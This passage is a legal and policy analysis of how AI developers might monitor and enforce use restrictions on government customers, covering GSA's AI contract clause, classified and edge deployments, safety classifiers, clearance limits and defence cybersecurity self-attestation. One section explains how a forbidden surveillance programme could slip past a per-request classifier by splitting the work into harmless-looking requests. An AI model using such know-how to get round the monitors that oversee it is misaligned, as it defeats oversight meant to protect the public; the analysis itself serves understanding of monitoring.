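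Other objections concerned companies that resell or host someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the clause departed from commercial practice and that integrators cannot control the models they build on. BSA, a software trade association, said companies that merely provide a model as a service would probably be unable to comply, and wanted GSA to exempt them unless they build and run custom systems for the government. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) in the trade publication FedScoop.

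These companies have a commercial interest in lighter duties, but their argument about integrators is sound. An integrator can promise to look after an agency's data on its own servers, but not how a developer will train or update a model, unless the developer has made the same promise to it.

GSA officials said at the July session that they wanted a clause that protects the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly. A spokesperson later said the revisions reduced duplicate compliance work and made the clause more workable commercially. Data protection is a good reason for much of the clause, but it doesn't explain the March licence or the ban on refusals, since an agency can keep its data safe and still accept limits on how it uses a model. The goal of quick adoption explains them better, because an agency with one standard licence doesn't have to study each developer's policy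 before it buys.

### The final clause

GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a category of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, could use it immediately and could choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA was scheduled to add it to the price-list contracts on 6 November.

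The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It covers chatbots, agents, and office software with an AI feature, and would normally cover an integrator's platform that contains a developer's model. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems.

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting contractor policies and terms of service, as Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also overrides "click-wrap" and "browse-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button or by using a website. Developers usually publish their acceptable use policies in these forms, so a developer can't rely on an official's click on "I agree" to restore a restriction that the clause overrides.

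The override applies only to "conflicting" terms. If the government has the right to use the model for every lawful purpose, a ban on any lawful use conflicts with that right and is overridden. If the government's right covers only the purpose of the contract, a ban on uses outside that purpose doesn't conflict with it, and both terms can stand. One draft granted the broader right and the other the narrower one. GSA rewrote the text after each round of comments, so neither draft is a reliable guide to the final licence or its treatment of refusals. A developer that sells through GSA has to compare its policy with the final licence and with the purpose stated in each order.

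A developer that wants certainty can ask the agency to write the restriction into the order, in the agency's own words, so that it is no longer only a vendor's policy. However, the agency can refuse to include it.

### Who has to report what

According to Wiley, the final clause requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of it. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and must pass the clause down to those that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data. It shows compliance through these flow-downs, its vetting records, and subcontractors' attestations that they comply. A false attestation may create liability under the False Claims Act.

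In the March draft, GSA applied the 72-hour deadline to security incidents such as a suspected break-in, which contractors in many fields already have to report. The final clause instead requires the contractor to report its own breach of contract to its customer within 72 hours.

Will also reports that the contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less accurate. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and it can suspend its use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with performance problems.

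These clauses help the government enforce the contractor's promises. The government learns of violations from the contractor, can test the product, and can stop using it. If it terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, it can recover part of the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

A developer with a use restriction would need similar rights against the agency, which would have to report any forbidden use within a fixed time, keep records of how officials use the model, and let someone outside the office check those records. The March draft included none of these rights. The only real duty it placed on the government was not to disclose the contractor's confidential documents. The draft required the contractor to supply tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed government data, but the government kept the records. It also restricted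 the contractor's access to that data, which makes it harder for the contractor to discover misuse independently.

The duties Wiley lists from the final clause likewise all fall on the contractor. The contractor must tell the army within three days if a subcontractor mishandles the army office's letters in a way that materially violates the clause. But none of the listed duties requires anyone to tell the developer if the army's analyst uses the same letters to build files that the developer's policy forbids.

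## Whether the developer can see how the government uses its model

None of the published clauses requires an agency to tell a developer about a forbidden use, so the developer has to find out for itself. Tillipman argues that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a developer can keep in place once its model is inside a government system or another company's platform.

How much a company can see depends on which part of the work it does. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, GSA's June draft distinguished four roles: training the model, hosting it on servers, setting it up for a particular task, and delivering the finished product to officials. GSA dropped these definitions from the final clause, but they help explain who has the records. Requests and answers pass through the host's servers and the finished product, so a company that only trains the model doesn't receive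 them.

### Where the model runs

When officials use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer has the full text of every request and answer, any attached files, the time and the account name. It can store and search all of this unless the contract forbids it. If an army analyst attached the letters their office had received and asked the model for a file on each person who wrote one, the developer would have the request and the letters in its records. It wouldn't know what the office did with the files the model produced.

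A classified cloud produces the same records, but they stay on a network that is cut off from the public internet. The developer can read them only through employees who hold security clearances and have the government's permission to use the network. OpenAI's February agreement is for a classified cloud. OpenAI wrote that it runs its own safety stack there, that cleared engineers will help the government, and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It did not say in the announcement whether these employees can read individual requests or only help with technical problems.

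When officials use a model through an integrator, they log in to the integrator's product, which sends requests to the model. The integrator can record who asked, from which office and for which task. The model may receive only a fragment of the work, such as a page of text and an instruction to list the place names in it. The developer can read whatever the integrator agrees to pass on, but if the network is classified, only an employee with a security clearance can receive it. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks this way, through Palantir.

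The developer sees least when a copy of the model runs on a drone, vehicle or laptop in the field, which engineers call edge deployment. Any log is on the device, which the military holds. Refusals that the developer trained into the model still work, but the developer doesn't learn about them unless the military sends the log back.

OpenAI says it will not put its models on such devices, and concludes that its technology cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on board. This is persuasive for a weapon that has to choose a target after losing its radio link, but software can also choose targets before launch. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running on Palantir's Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran. If a military sent a list of such targets to its weapons without anyone checking it, a model on a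 distant server would have selected the targets. A developer with access to the server's records could see the list, but not whether anyone had checked it.

### What Anthropic knew about Venezuela and Minab

Two military operations in 2026 suggest how little Anthropic could learn about Claude's use on Palantir's platform.

On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic submitted those reports to a federal appeals court in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) covers the court's September ruling. In a memorandum giving the Pentagon's account, Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic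 suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

Whatever the executive meant, Anthropic would have had less reason to ask Palantir if it had its own record of the requests. The answer would probably not have revealed a breach, because a raid by soldiers to capture a foreign president is not mass surveillance of Americans and does not appear to be lethal autonomous warfare. But the Pentagon later cited the question as one of its reasons for excluding Anthropic, so other developers may hesitate to ask similar questions.

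The other operation was part of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The military was using Maven to help select targets, and Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said a human makes the final decision.

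If Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in this strike, he can hardly have known from Anthropic's records that a person had approved the strike. His assurance presumably rested on how the military is supposed to use the system. But compliance with Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare depends on whether a person actually made the decision.

More than three months after the war began, Amodei, who would presumably decide whether to complain to the Pentagon, did not have the facts. A colleague with a clearance might have known them and been unable to tell him. The Pentagon could have supplied the facts, but according to Newsweek it had not released its findings by 26 November.

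### How a safety stack would catch a forbidden use

OpenAI's solution is to run the checks itself. It claims that its cloud-only arrangement will "enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. By contrast, it says, other companies reduced their technical guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

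Suppose the analyst with the purchased location data asks OpenAI's model to list every phone that was at a mosque in Tulsa on one day. A safety stack would typically handle the request as follows.

1. The request reaches the server together with the analyst's account details, the location data and the earlier conversation.
2. A classifier, often a smaller model that the developer has trained on examples of forbidden and permitted requests, gives the request a score. A score of 0.9 might mean that it very probably involves surveillance of Americans.
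3. The system compares the score with limits that the developer has set. It refuses a request with a very high score. If the score is only fairly high, it answers but flags the request for review. The model may also refuse by itself because of its training.
4. A cleared employee reads the flagged request and the conversation around it. If it doesn't look like a false alarm, the employee raises it with the company's cleared managers or with the Pentagon.

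Refusing a restricted use prevents it, while flagging it allows the use but leaves evidence that the developer can raise with the agency later.

Flags are useful only if the company has enough people to read them. Suppose officials send a million requests a day and ten of them are forbidden. The classifier catches nine of the ten, but also flags 1% of the permitted requests. The reviewers receive about 10,000 false alarms and nine real cases. If one person can read 200 requests a day, the company needs about 50 cleared reviewers. It would need fewer if it flagged only the requests with the highest scores, but it would miss more forbidden ones.

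A safety stack works much better for a restriction on who may use the service, such as OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA. If OpenAI controls the accounts, it can block any NSA account without judging what its users type, though it might not notice another office running a task on the NSA's behalf.

### What a safety stack would miss

An office can divide a forbidden programme into ordinary-looking requests, either to avoid detection or because people usually divide large projects into small tasks. For example, one clerk asks the model to copy the names from the captions of protest photographs, another asks it to match a list of names with addresses, and a third asks it to summarise some public posts. Somebody then combines the results in a spreadsheet, without using the model, to make a file on each protester. A classifier that scored each request separately might not have flagged any of the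 requests.

The developer could look for patterns across many requests instead. It would have to store the requests for weeks and link the accounts that belong to the same programme. It could do this on its own servers if the contract allows it, but on an integrator's platform it may not know which office sent a request.

The stack also has little information about the purpose of a request. An analyst might upload 40,000 phone locations and ask which phones spent the night within a kilometre of an army base. The analyst could be looking for a foreign spy or monitoring the people who live in the next town. The request would be the same in both cases, so neither a classifier nor a reviewer could tell from it whether the analyst had broken OpenAI's March ban on intentional surveillance.

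Whether a use violates a weapons restriction often depends on what happens after the model answers. A commander's staff might ask a model to rank 50 sites by military value. The wording of the request doesn't show whether an officer will spend an hour checking the ranking or software will send it directly to a weapon. OpenAI's engineers might find out if they worked beside the staff, but a classifier on the server could not detect the difference.

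These gaps weaken OpenAI's claim of independent verification. Its classifiers could catch an official who openly asks for something forbidden, and its staff might notice more. But to confirm that nobody had crossed a red line, OpenAI would also need to know why officials made their requests and what they did with the answers, and it depends largely on the Pentagon for that information.

### Whom a cleared employee can tell

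An employee who recognises a forbidden use may be unable to report it to the people who could act on it. Everyone with a US security clearance signs a non-disclosure agreement, and passing classified information to an unauthorised person can be a crime. An authorised person must have a clearance and need the information for official work.

If the analyst's programme is classified, the reviewer cannot describe it to a journalist or to any colleague without a clearance, even the company's chief executive or the lawyer who negotiated the restriction. The company therefore needs cleared managers and lawyers who have permission to know about the programme. Otherwise, its reviewer could discover a breach and the company could do nothing about it.

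The reviewer can report to some official channels, such as the Pentagon's inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress. These channels are suited to reports of illegal conduct, waste or abuse of power. A lawful use that breaks a developer's restriction may be none of these, and an inspector general has no obvious duty to enforce a company's terms.

Secrecy also makes it harder to improve the classifier. When it misses a forbidden request, engineers would normally add that request to the training examples. On a classified network, the missed request may be classified. Cleared engineers then have to retrain the classifier inside the network, or write a similar example that they can take outside. The government also grants the clearances, so the people who check on the Pentagon need the government's continuing approval to do their jobs.

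### When the Pentagon treats a refusal as a defect

OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety stack and will not deploy models without guardrails. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use. She thinks Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon's answer, because she reads its rule against usage policy constraints as covering software refusals as well as contract terms. On that reading, the department doesn't want to rely on a model that refuses lawful requests.

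Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon takes this view. OpenAI says the disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" came from an early Pentagon draft. If so, the Pentagon did ask for it. Sam Altman also told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That would give the Pentagon a commercial reason to put up with refusals, but a weaker one if a competitor offered a similar model that refused less.

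The Pentagon has reason to worry about refusals. Classifiers make mistakes, and an officer whose harmless request is refused in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to review it. A developer could reduce this risk by flagging most of the suspicious requests instead of refusing them. The officer would get an answer, and the developer would still have a record. But flagging wouldn't prevent the forbidden use, and the developer would depend entirely on having people who are allowed to read the flagged requests.

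Even if OpenAI fully controlled the classifiers, it would still have to decide what they should block, and much of its contract leaves that to the Pentagon's reading of law and policy. If OpenAI blocked more than the Pentagon considers unlawful, it would risk the dispute that Tillipman describes. If it followed the Pentagon's interpretation, its classifiers could catch an analyst who breaks the department's rules, but not a surveillance programme that the department's lawyers have approved.

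### GSA's limits on reading government data

For purchases through GSA, the contract can restrict which records a developer may read, even on its own servers. In its March draft, GSA treated everything officials put into an AI system and everything that came out, including logs and metadata, as government data. GSA exempted technical figures such as processing times and token counts (a measure of how much text the model handles), as long as they contained no government data or "government usage context".

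The draft required "eyes off" procedures, under which the company's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. The company had to record and justify each viewing, and the government could see the record. If a developer looked for a forbidden use by reading an agency's requests, the agency would know.

Such a search did not fit either exception well. A developer can provide a model without checking whether the customer keeps its promises. The exception for incidents fit slightly better. GSA's rule on reporting incidents used the definition of "incident" in a federal cybersecurity law, which includes violations of "acceptable use policies". But that phrase most naturally refers to an agency's rules for people who use its computers, not to a developer's rules for an agency.

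The draft also limited companies' use of government data to performing the contract, providing technical support and any other purpose that the contracting officer authorised in writing. It barred them from using the data to inform "strategy, operations or other business decisions". If a developer stopped serving an agency because of what it found in the logs, the agency could argue that the developer had used government data for a business decision. When the contract ended, the company had to delete the data unless the government directed otherwise, and deletion would destroy any evidence of a breach in the data.

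The same draft barred the system from refusing requests because of the developer's discretionary policies. Together, the two rules would have disabled most of the developer's safeguards on GSA contracts. Unless the agency agreed to relax the rules for its order, the system could not have blocked a lawful request that broke the developer's policy, and the developer's staff ordinarily could not have read a request that a classifier had flagged.

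Both companies and civil-liberties groups objected to the eyes-off rule. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, warned that the rule could prevent people from reviewing logs for security work, debugging and troubleshooting, which it thought especially troublesome where cloud providers, agencies and integrators share responsibility for a system. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) supported limits on access to personal data but feared that this rule could hinder routine safety checks and make it harder to notice a malfunctioning system. Because these objections concern the product's safety and reliability, they support a developer's case for reading logs but only indirectly support a right to check whether the customer has broken a promise.

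GSA replaced the general rule in June with more specific controls, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The June draft required the system to receive data and answer requests without human review during normal operation. Encryption had to make the data unreadable to the company's staff, and audit logs had to track activity without displaying the data. An automated classifier could still have run. The company might have learned, for example, that the classifier had flagged 300 requests from one office, but its staff could not ordinarily have read them. The company would have had reason to ask the agency about the requests, but the count alone would not have proved a breach.

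Integrators have their own reason to keep data away from developers. Contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers, as BSA told GSA, so an integrator that has promised to protect an agency's data runs less risk if the developer never receives it.

Will reports that under the final clause, companies that provide hosting, technical support, security and similar services may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. An ordinary software contract does not include checking how the customer uses the software, so a developer that wants to do this should ask the agency to include it in the order.

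GSA also defined "government usage context" in the final clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. It also covers records that support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Records can meet this test together even if none would alone. Tillipman had proposed a similar test at GSA's July listening session, and she told Will that the definition helps clarify which information needs protection.

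Security is a good reason to protect such records. A foreign spy who obtained an agency's usage figures might work out what it was investigating without reading any requests. But a developer would use the same figures to look for mass surveillance. If an office that normally sends 2,000 requests a day suddenly sent two million, the developer would want to know why. The definition probably covers that increase, because it is information about the office's workload. GSA's March draft exempted technical data, but the exemption would not have helped the developer because it did not apply to figures that contained usage context.

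## What defence cybersecurity clauses show about self-attestation

A developer that can't read an agency's requests could ask the agency to sign a yearly statement that nobody has used the model for a forbidden purpose. That would be a self-attestation, because the agency would be reporting on its own compliance. AI use restrictions are too new to show how reliable such statements would be. But the Pentagon has accepted contractors' self-attestations about cybersecurity for years, and auditors have since compared some of them with the companies' actual networks.

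### The duty and the score

Defence contractors often hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, requires contractors that keep such information on their own networks to follow NIST SP 800-171. This publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology contains 110 security requirements on matters such as how users log in, who may open which files and how the company responds to a break-in. According to DIBCAC (2020), a briefing by the Pentagon's team of assessors, contractors had to comply as soon as possible and no later than 31 December 2017.

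These requirements are much easier to test than a ban on "mass" surveillance. Whether a network asks users for a second proof of identity, for example, is a yes-or-no question. But for almost three years after the deadline, no standard clause required contractors to report a score. Contractors accepted the security clause with the rest of the contract, and the Pentagon generally took their word that they were complying.

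The Pentagon added two clauses, DFARS 252.204-7019 and 252.204-7020, to new contracts from 30 November 2020. They require a contractor to post a score in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the Pentagon's supplier database, and to cooperate if the government decides to carry out its own assessment.

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out how to calculate the score. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts five, three or one for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A partly met requirement usually counts as unmet. Suppose a small company that makes aircraft brackets has four gaps.

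| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| No second proof of identity at login | 5 |
| No scans for known software vulnerabilities | 5 |
| No regular assessment of security risks | 3 |
| No limit on failed login attempts | 1 |

The company loses 14 points and reports 96. The lowest possible score is -203, a loss of 313 points. The reporting rule has no pass mark, so the company can still win a contract if it posts its score and a date by which it expects to reach 110.

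A contractor scores itself by reviewing its security plan. Clause 7020, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2021), gives this score a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated it. Government assessors can produce a more reliable score by examining the contractor's documents or, in the most thorough assessment, by watching the controls work.

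### What the audits found

The first department-wide check came in July 2019, almost 19 months after the deadline. At the defense secretary's request, the Pentagon's inspector general selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. The inspector general's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports that the auditors then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or involved no sensitive information, or because that information was kept on government networks. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine remaining contractors. These included weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities, and sensitive files on unprotected removable drives.

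The auditors also visited a tenth contractor to see whether it had fixed weaknesses found in an earlier audit. It doesn't belong in the count, because the auditors already had reason to suspect it.

The auditors did not choose the other nine contractors at random and may have favoured riskier companies, so their result can't give a failure rate for the whole industry. It is still hard to reconcile with widespread compliance. If half of all contractors had met every requirement, only about one in 500 random samples of nine would have consisted entirely of contractors with deficiencies. However, the audit doesn't show how far short the nine fell, because a contractor with one minor gap would have counted as deficient even with a score of 109.

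The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before or after awarding a contract. They also did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information, and an office that doesn't know whether a clause matters to a contract is unlikely to check whether the contractor is obeying it.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) examined ten universities and research companies. Five did not restrict removable drives, four did not enforce strong logins, four left unused accounts open and two did not encrypt their workstations. For each type of control the auditors listed, at least half of the ten had no failure. This suggests that contractors typically did part of what they had promised.

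The contracting officers for these ten had not checked compliance either. The new reporting rule did not cover the contracts the auditors reviewed, because it applied only to contracts the Pentagon awarded or extended after 30 November 2020. The inspector general recommended assessing contractors under older contracts too. The Pentagon's head of contracting policy disagreed, saying this would require new rules and negotiations and substantially burden the department. The inspector general replied that contracting officers already had the authority to do this.

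By the end of 2023, the DoD Inspector General had published five audits in six years on contractors' inconsistent compliance with the same standard. Its staff had also supported five investigations since 2022.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's own computer systems. Pub K Group's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards* reports that the systems for sensitive information met only 78% of the requirements the Pentagon imposes on contractors. This matters for use restrictions because they too would require the government to follow a rule inside its own offices. It did not fully follow this one, even though it had chosen the standard and did not object to its purpose.

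None of these audits compared self-reported scores with independent ones. DIBCAC can make that comparison, and it has assessed contractors since a pilot in June 2019. But there seem to be no published totals for its results, so the typical gap between a contractor's score and DIBCAC's is unknown. The known gaps are probably larger than average, because the public mainly learns of a gap when it leads to a legal settlement, and prosecutors have little reason to pursue a contractor whose score was nearly right.

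A survey offers some indirect evidence. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that contractors' mean self-assessed score was 51, according to CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. If that is roughly right, many contractors admit that they don't comply, more than eight years after the deadline. The share who were highly confident in their readiness fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026, perhaps because outside assessments were approaching and companies looked at their networks more carefully.

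### LOGZONE's perfect score

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, held two contracts to manage property for a Navy oceanographic command. Both contained clauses 7012, 7019 and 7020, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). In October 2021 the company gave itself 110, the highest possible score, but DIBCAC assessed it in February 2024 and gave it -170.

LOGZONE had therefore lost 280 of the 313 points available. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, it must have failed at least 56 of the 110. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that some of the missing controls could have led to "significant exploitation of the system" or the theft of sensitive defence information. A gap of 280 points is hard to explain by a reasonable misreading of a few requirements or by security getting worse over two years.

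| Date | Event | Months after the self-score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Navy awards the first contract | -7 |
| May 2021 | Alleged violations begin | -5 |
| October 2021 | LOGZONE reports 110 | 0 |
| November 2022 | Navy awards the second contract | 13 |
| February 2024 | DIBCAC's assessment gives -170 | 28 |
| March 2025 | Period of alleged violations ends | 41 |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE settles | 56 |

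The false score went uncorrected for 28 months, and the government then took another 28 months to reach a settlement. The Navy awarded the second contract during the first 28 months, presumably with the perfect score still on file. The government alleged that, for 13 months after DIBCAC's assessment found the gaps, LOGZONE continued to violate the requirements and send the Navy invoices.

LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. It did not admit liability, and no court decided whether it knew its score was wrong. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) reports that the Navy paid LOGZONE $682,193 under the two contracts during the period. The settlement equalled about 74% of that revenue.

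Whistleblowers prompted other recent settlements of this kind, but this case began with the government's own assessment. The Justice Department did not say why DIBCAC chose LOGZONE. If it did so because a perfect score from a small logistics company looked suspicious, the case is weak evidence about the average contractor. It still shows how long a very inaccurate score can go uncorrected even when the standard is numerical and the government has the right to inspect and a team of inspectors.

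### CMMC and the attempt to add outside checks

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify contractors' reports about themselves. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the programme to the inspector general's 2019 audit. The Pentagon established it in 2020, simplified it after small companies complained about its complexity and cost, and issued the main rule in October 2024. The programme was largely on hold from 2022 until that rule, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. It began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025.

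CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, companies that hold only routine contract information check themselves against 15 basic requirements every year. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which contractors already had to meet under clause 7012. CMMC newly requires companies with defence-related sensitive information to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years. At Level 3, for the most critical information, DIBCAC does the assessment and the company has to meet 24 further requirements.

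Even a certified company would have to attest to its own compliance each year, and nobody outside would ordinarily check again until the three years were up.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme in phases. During the first, most contractors continued to assess themselves. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessments a condition of winning many contracts. Even on that schedule, the requirement would have taken effect almost nine years after the original deadline for the controls.

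The programme also had too few assessors. About 80,000 companies would have needed an outside assessment, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025. To assess every company once in three years, each firm would have needed to complete about 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), experts said the programme needed thousands of assessors.

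GAO found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would deal with a shortage of assessors. Officials said that the supply of assessors was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that companies had put the controls in place. In March 2026, the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for a shortage, and four months later it suspended the second phase.

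### Why the Pentagon suspended the second phase

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced the suspension on 13 July 2026. In her memo, she called the programme's burdens "significant and often prohibitive", according to Holland & Knight (2026). In a second memo, Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, told officials to remove requirements for outside and DIBCAC certification from solicitations and existing contracts, as Byte Back (2026) reports.

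The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) gives two main reasons for the pause: compliance costs too much, especially for small companies, and these costs are driving innovative suppliers out of defence work, which would delay equipment that the military needs. The statement doesn't mention the shortage of assessors, which people in the industry cited as a further reason. That shortage would have been a serious obstacle whether or not it influenced the decision.

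Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Pentagon had earlier put an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure may include preparing for an assessment as well as the assessor's fee. If it also includes installing the controls, an honest contractor would have to spend that part even without an assessor, because contractors had already agreed to install them by the end of 2017.

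The Pentagon's concern about losing suppliers is still reasonable. A small company with one defence contract may decide that the contract isn't worth an expensive assessment, even if the company's security is good. If that company is the only maker of a part, losing it may hurt the military more than certifying it would help.

Critics replied that the Pentagon had already tried the alternative. Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment firm, said in *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) that "the buddy system doesn't work" and that everybody had been falsely reporting perfect scores. That is an exaggeration, at least now, if the average self-score is 51. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, defended the programme and opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms,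 called the programme's private, market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy".

All three have a stake in CMMC, but the inspector general does not sell assessments, and its audits support their main point. Contractors who checked themselves often failed to meet the requirements, and the Pentagon often didn't know.

The suspension did not change contractors' duty under clause 7012. The Pentagon said it would enforce the standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", and contractors remain liable for false scores. For most companies, this is close to the arrangement under which LOGZONE reported a score of 110.

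### What the reform task force has proposed

Davies set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. It included officials from the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the White House, and she promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The Pentagon also asked companies for comments, which the task force would use to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", in words quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy. So before the Pentagon heard whether self-assessment was reliable enough to replace outside checks, it had already decided to reduce the burden.

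It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many came from contractors that the programme affects. They know its costs well, but their support for the pause is weak evidence about whether their own scores are accurate.

Davies said in September that the programme should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. By 27 October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports.

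Davies's criticism of occasional assessments is fair, because a company that passes in February may switch off a control in October. But a self-score is also a snapshot, and nobody else has checked it. Her argument supports more frequent or continuous checking, which would cost contractors less only if software could do most of it.

### What a late check can still find

LOGZONE's gaps were still there when DIBCAC arrived, because a missing control stays missing until someone installs it. Misuse of an AI model may leave much less evidence. An analyst can run a forbidden search in a minute, and two years later the only trace may be a log entry. If the agency has deleted the log, and the developer never had a copy or had to delete it when the contract ended, even a thorough inspection may find nothing. A 28-month delay could therefore make a breach of a use restriction impossible to prove.

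Accurate attestation would also be harder for a government buyer than for a defence contractor. A contractor's security manager can test each of 110 requirements. An official who attests that nobody in a large command has misused a model has to vouch for what thousands of people used it for. The official might sign in good faith and be wrong, and the developer would have no way to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate false statement.

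The Pentagon could inspect its contractors' networks, but its own auditors repeatedly found that contracting officers had not checked. An AI developer would first have to persuade an agency to allow inspections. The agency would have good reasons to refuse, including secrecy, and less to gain than the Pentagon had from CMMC. The Pentagon suspended outside checks that protected its own information because they were too expensive for its suppliers, so it is unlikely to accept intrusive checks on its own staff to protect a supplier's policy.

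The Pentagon assigns only "Low" confidence to a contractor's own score, so a developer should place no more confidence than that in an agency's unsupported statement. It may have reason to place less, because a contractor that knowingly reports a false score risks losing much of the money it received under the contract.

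## How false compliance statements are punished under the False Claims Act

The contractor's risk comes from the False Claims Act (FCA), which Congress passed during the Civil War to combat fraud by military suppliers. Most of the money the government recovers under the Act now comes from health care, but the same rules apply to a defence contractor that lies about its network.

### What the government has to prove

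A company is liable if it knowingly presents a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a false record that is material to such a claim. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit sets out these rules in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (LAW.co, 2026). The government therefore has to show a claim for payment, a falsehood, knowledge and materiality.

Suppose the small company that makes aircraft brackets reports a cybersecurity score of 110 when it should report 96, then sends the army twelve monthly invoices of $10,000. Each invoice is a claim. Even if the invoices describe the brackets correctly, the company has lied about its score and has not disclosed the promised controls it never installed.

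The Act's definition of knowledge covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lying, so a manager who enters a score of 110 without opening the security plan can be liable. An honest misreading of an unclear requirement does not count as knowledge. A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or could influence, the government's decision to pay. Hogan Lovells notes that the Justice Department bases its cases on the contract, so a company can be liable without a data breach.

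The company then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 the penalty was between about $14,300 and $28,600. If a court treated the whole $120,000 as the army's loss, the bracket company would owe $360,000 in damages and between about $172,000 and $343,000 in penalties. The company would argue that the army received usable brackets and lost only the value of the missing security. If that value were $12,000, the damages would fall to $36,000, but the penalties would stay the same, so a small company could hardly risk a trial.

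### Why continued payment weakens a case

The Supreme Court set the current test for materiality in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income people, for counselling by staff who lacked the required licences and supervision. A teenage patient died, and her parents sued under the Act. The clinic argued that its bills contained no false statement. The Court ruled that a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it names specific services but does not disclose a breach of an important requirement.

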